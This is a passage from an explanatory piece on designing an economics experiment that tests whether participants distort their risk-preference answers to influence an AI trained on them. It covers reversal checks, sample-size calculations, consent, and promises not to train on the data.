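The most informative check is to reverse the link between report and agent. In an extra group, the number of safe choices the agent makes is 12 minus the number the participant makes, and the participant knows this. Suppose Ana would truthfully make six safe choices but wants the agent to make seven. To influence it, she would make seven herself under the ordinary link and five under the reversed link. If the mere mention of an AI had made her cautious, or if she felt watched, she would err in the same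 direction under both links.

Reversal should also change how the answers rank participants by caution. Someone who would truthfully make three safe choices, and wants an agent that makes four, does best to make about six, while someone whose true number is eight, and who wants nine, does best to make about five. The bolder person looks more cautious than the cautious one. Random ticking would weaken the relation between true attitudes and answers, but wouldn't reverse it.

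However, a reversed link practically invites people to answer strategically, and some may think the researcher wants them to. It can show that people are able and willing to steer an agent once the rule is obvious, but they may not do so under an ordinary link. People who misunderstand the rule would also make the reversal look weaker than it is.

Finally, the researcher can look for answers that bunch at the ends of the list. Ben had a reason to choose an answer at the end when his answer had little weight but affected many people he cared about. Some people really are that cautious, though, and others tick one column without reading.

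The researcher can detect some careless exaggeration of caution in row 10, where both options are certain and B pays more. A careful exaggerator can tick A in rows 1 to 9 and then choose B for $3.85, while someone who ticks A in every row gets only $2.00 in row 10. To detect careless exaggeration of boldness, the researcher can add a row with no chance of the higher prize, in which A pays $1.60 and B pays $0.10. Neither row distinguishes exaggeration from a truly extreme attitude. To do that, the researcher has to compare how many people reach each end of the scale in the agent groups and in the payment-only group.

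### How many people the test needs

The number of people required in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the number of safe choices and δ is the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If σ is 1.8 rows, which is an assumption that a pilot study should check, detecting half a row takes

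2 × 7.84 × 3.24 / 0.25 ≈ 203 people per group,

or a little over 800 for the four groups. If the researcher compares three groups with the payment-only group and corrects for the three chances of a false alarm, he needs about 270 in each.

Groups of 30, as in Klockmann and colleagues' experiment, would reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.3 rows. The ultimatum-game effects of 0.36 to 0.7 standard deviations would correspond to 0.65 to 1.25 rows. But people may care less about an AI's attitude to risk than about its fairness, so it would be unwise to plan for effects that large.

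The checks need very different sample sizes. If reversing the link turns a half-row distortion into an equal one in the opposite direction, the two groups differ by a full row, and about 50 people in each are enough to detect it. Raising the chance that the list pays from one in five to certainty should reduce the distortion by only about a quarter of a row. Detecting that change takes roughly 1,700 people in each of four groups, because the researcher has to compare two differences, each with its own error. The reversal is therefore the better choice for a researcher with a limited budget.

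A second price list can also save money. Everyone would fill in this list, which affects only their pay, before reading about the agent. If the numbers of safe choices on the two lists have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the payment-only list cuts the required sample roughly in half. The payment-only list has to come first because people may otherwise carry over habits they formed while training an AI. But some may repeat their earlier choices to appear consistent, which would hide part of the distortion.

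### Why the researcher can't hide the AI

Training an AI on everyone's answers but telling only half of the participants would be simpler, but the other half would be steering a system without having agreed to it, and might expose themselves or others to risks they would have refused. As Treiman and colleagues note in *Opting In?*, privacy rules increasingly require organisations to disclose AI training and get explicit consent.

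Secrecy also threatens later studies. A payment-only group is useful only if its members believe their answers affect nothing but their payment. If participants learn that researchers have secretly trained an AI on such answers, they have good reason to doubt the same promise next time. Economists generally avoid deceiving subjects because people who suspect a payment rule is a trick won't respond to it properly.

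Saying nothing is honest if the researcher doesn't use the answers for an AI, but then the comparison group reads a different text from the others, as in the ultimatum games. Describing all four uses to everyone avoids both problems. People who object to any of the uses can leave before the draw. The groups therefore remain comparable, although the results may not apply to people like those who left.

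A researcher might also collect answers for payment alone and ask afterwards for permission to train an AI on them. The first participants wouldn't expect the request, so they would have no reason to distort their answers. But those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and once people expect the request, they can answer with it in mind.

### Promises not to train on the answers

The researcher has to promise the payment-only group that no AI will learn from their answers. If Ana doubts him, she may distort her answers almost as much as someone with an agent. The groups will then look alike, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that nobody tried to influence the AI.

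A company's current policy is a weak basis for such a promise. EMARKETER, a market-research firm, reported that Anthropic began training on users' conversations by default, so users who objected had to opt out. Anthropic used to delete chats within 30 days, but it now keeps them for five years if the user accepts the new terms. A stronger promise would be written into each participant's contract and would still cover her answers if the policy changed. The researcher could also leave the data with an independent body, set a date for deleting them and agree to a penalty if he breaks the promise.

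To find out whether such measures matter, he could randomly give some participants a plain promise and others the same promise with an outside auditor. That is safer than asking participants whether they believed him, because the survey in Alberta showed that answers to such questions depend on when people are asked.

Even a promise that everyone believes has limits. Many economics journals ask researchers to publish their data so that others can check the results. Once the answers are public, any developer can train on them, and a licence that forbids this is hard to enforce. The researcher can instead publish only summaries, or let other researchers analyse the data on a secure server. But if he reports that the average coefficient is 0.5, a developer can still build that number into an AI. Ben could hope to influence the AI by shifting the average, though with hundreds of participants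 his effect would be tiny.

A promise may also fail to change the answers of people who are used to training machines. The ultimatum-game players kept up their new behaviour after Treiman and colleagues told them the training was over, and nearly half of the listeners in Cen and colleagues' survey said they already try to shape their recommendations on ordinary platforms. If such habits carry over to choices between gambles, the payment-only group's answers will contain some of the same distortion as the other groups' answers, and comparing the groups will not reveal the shared part.
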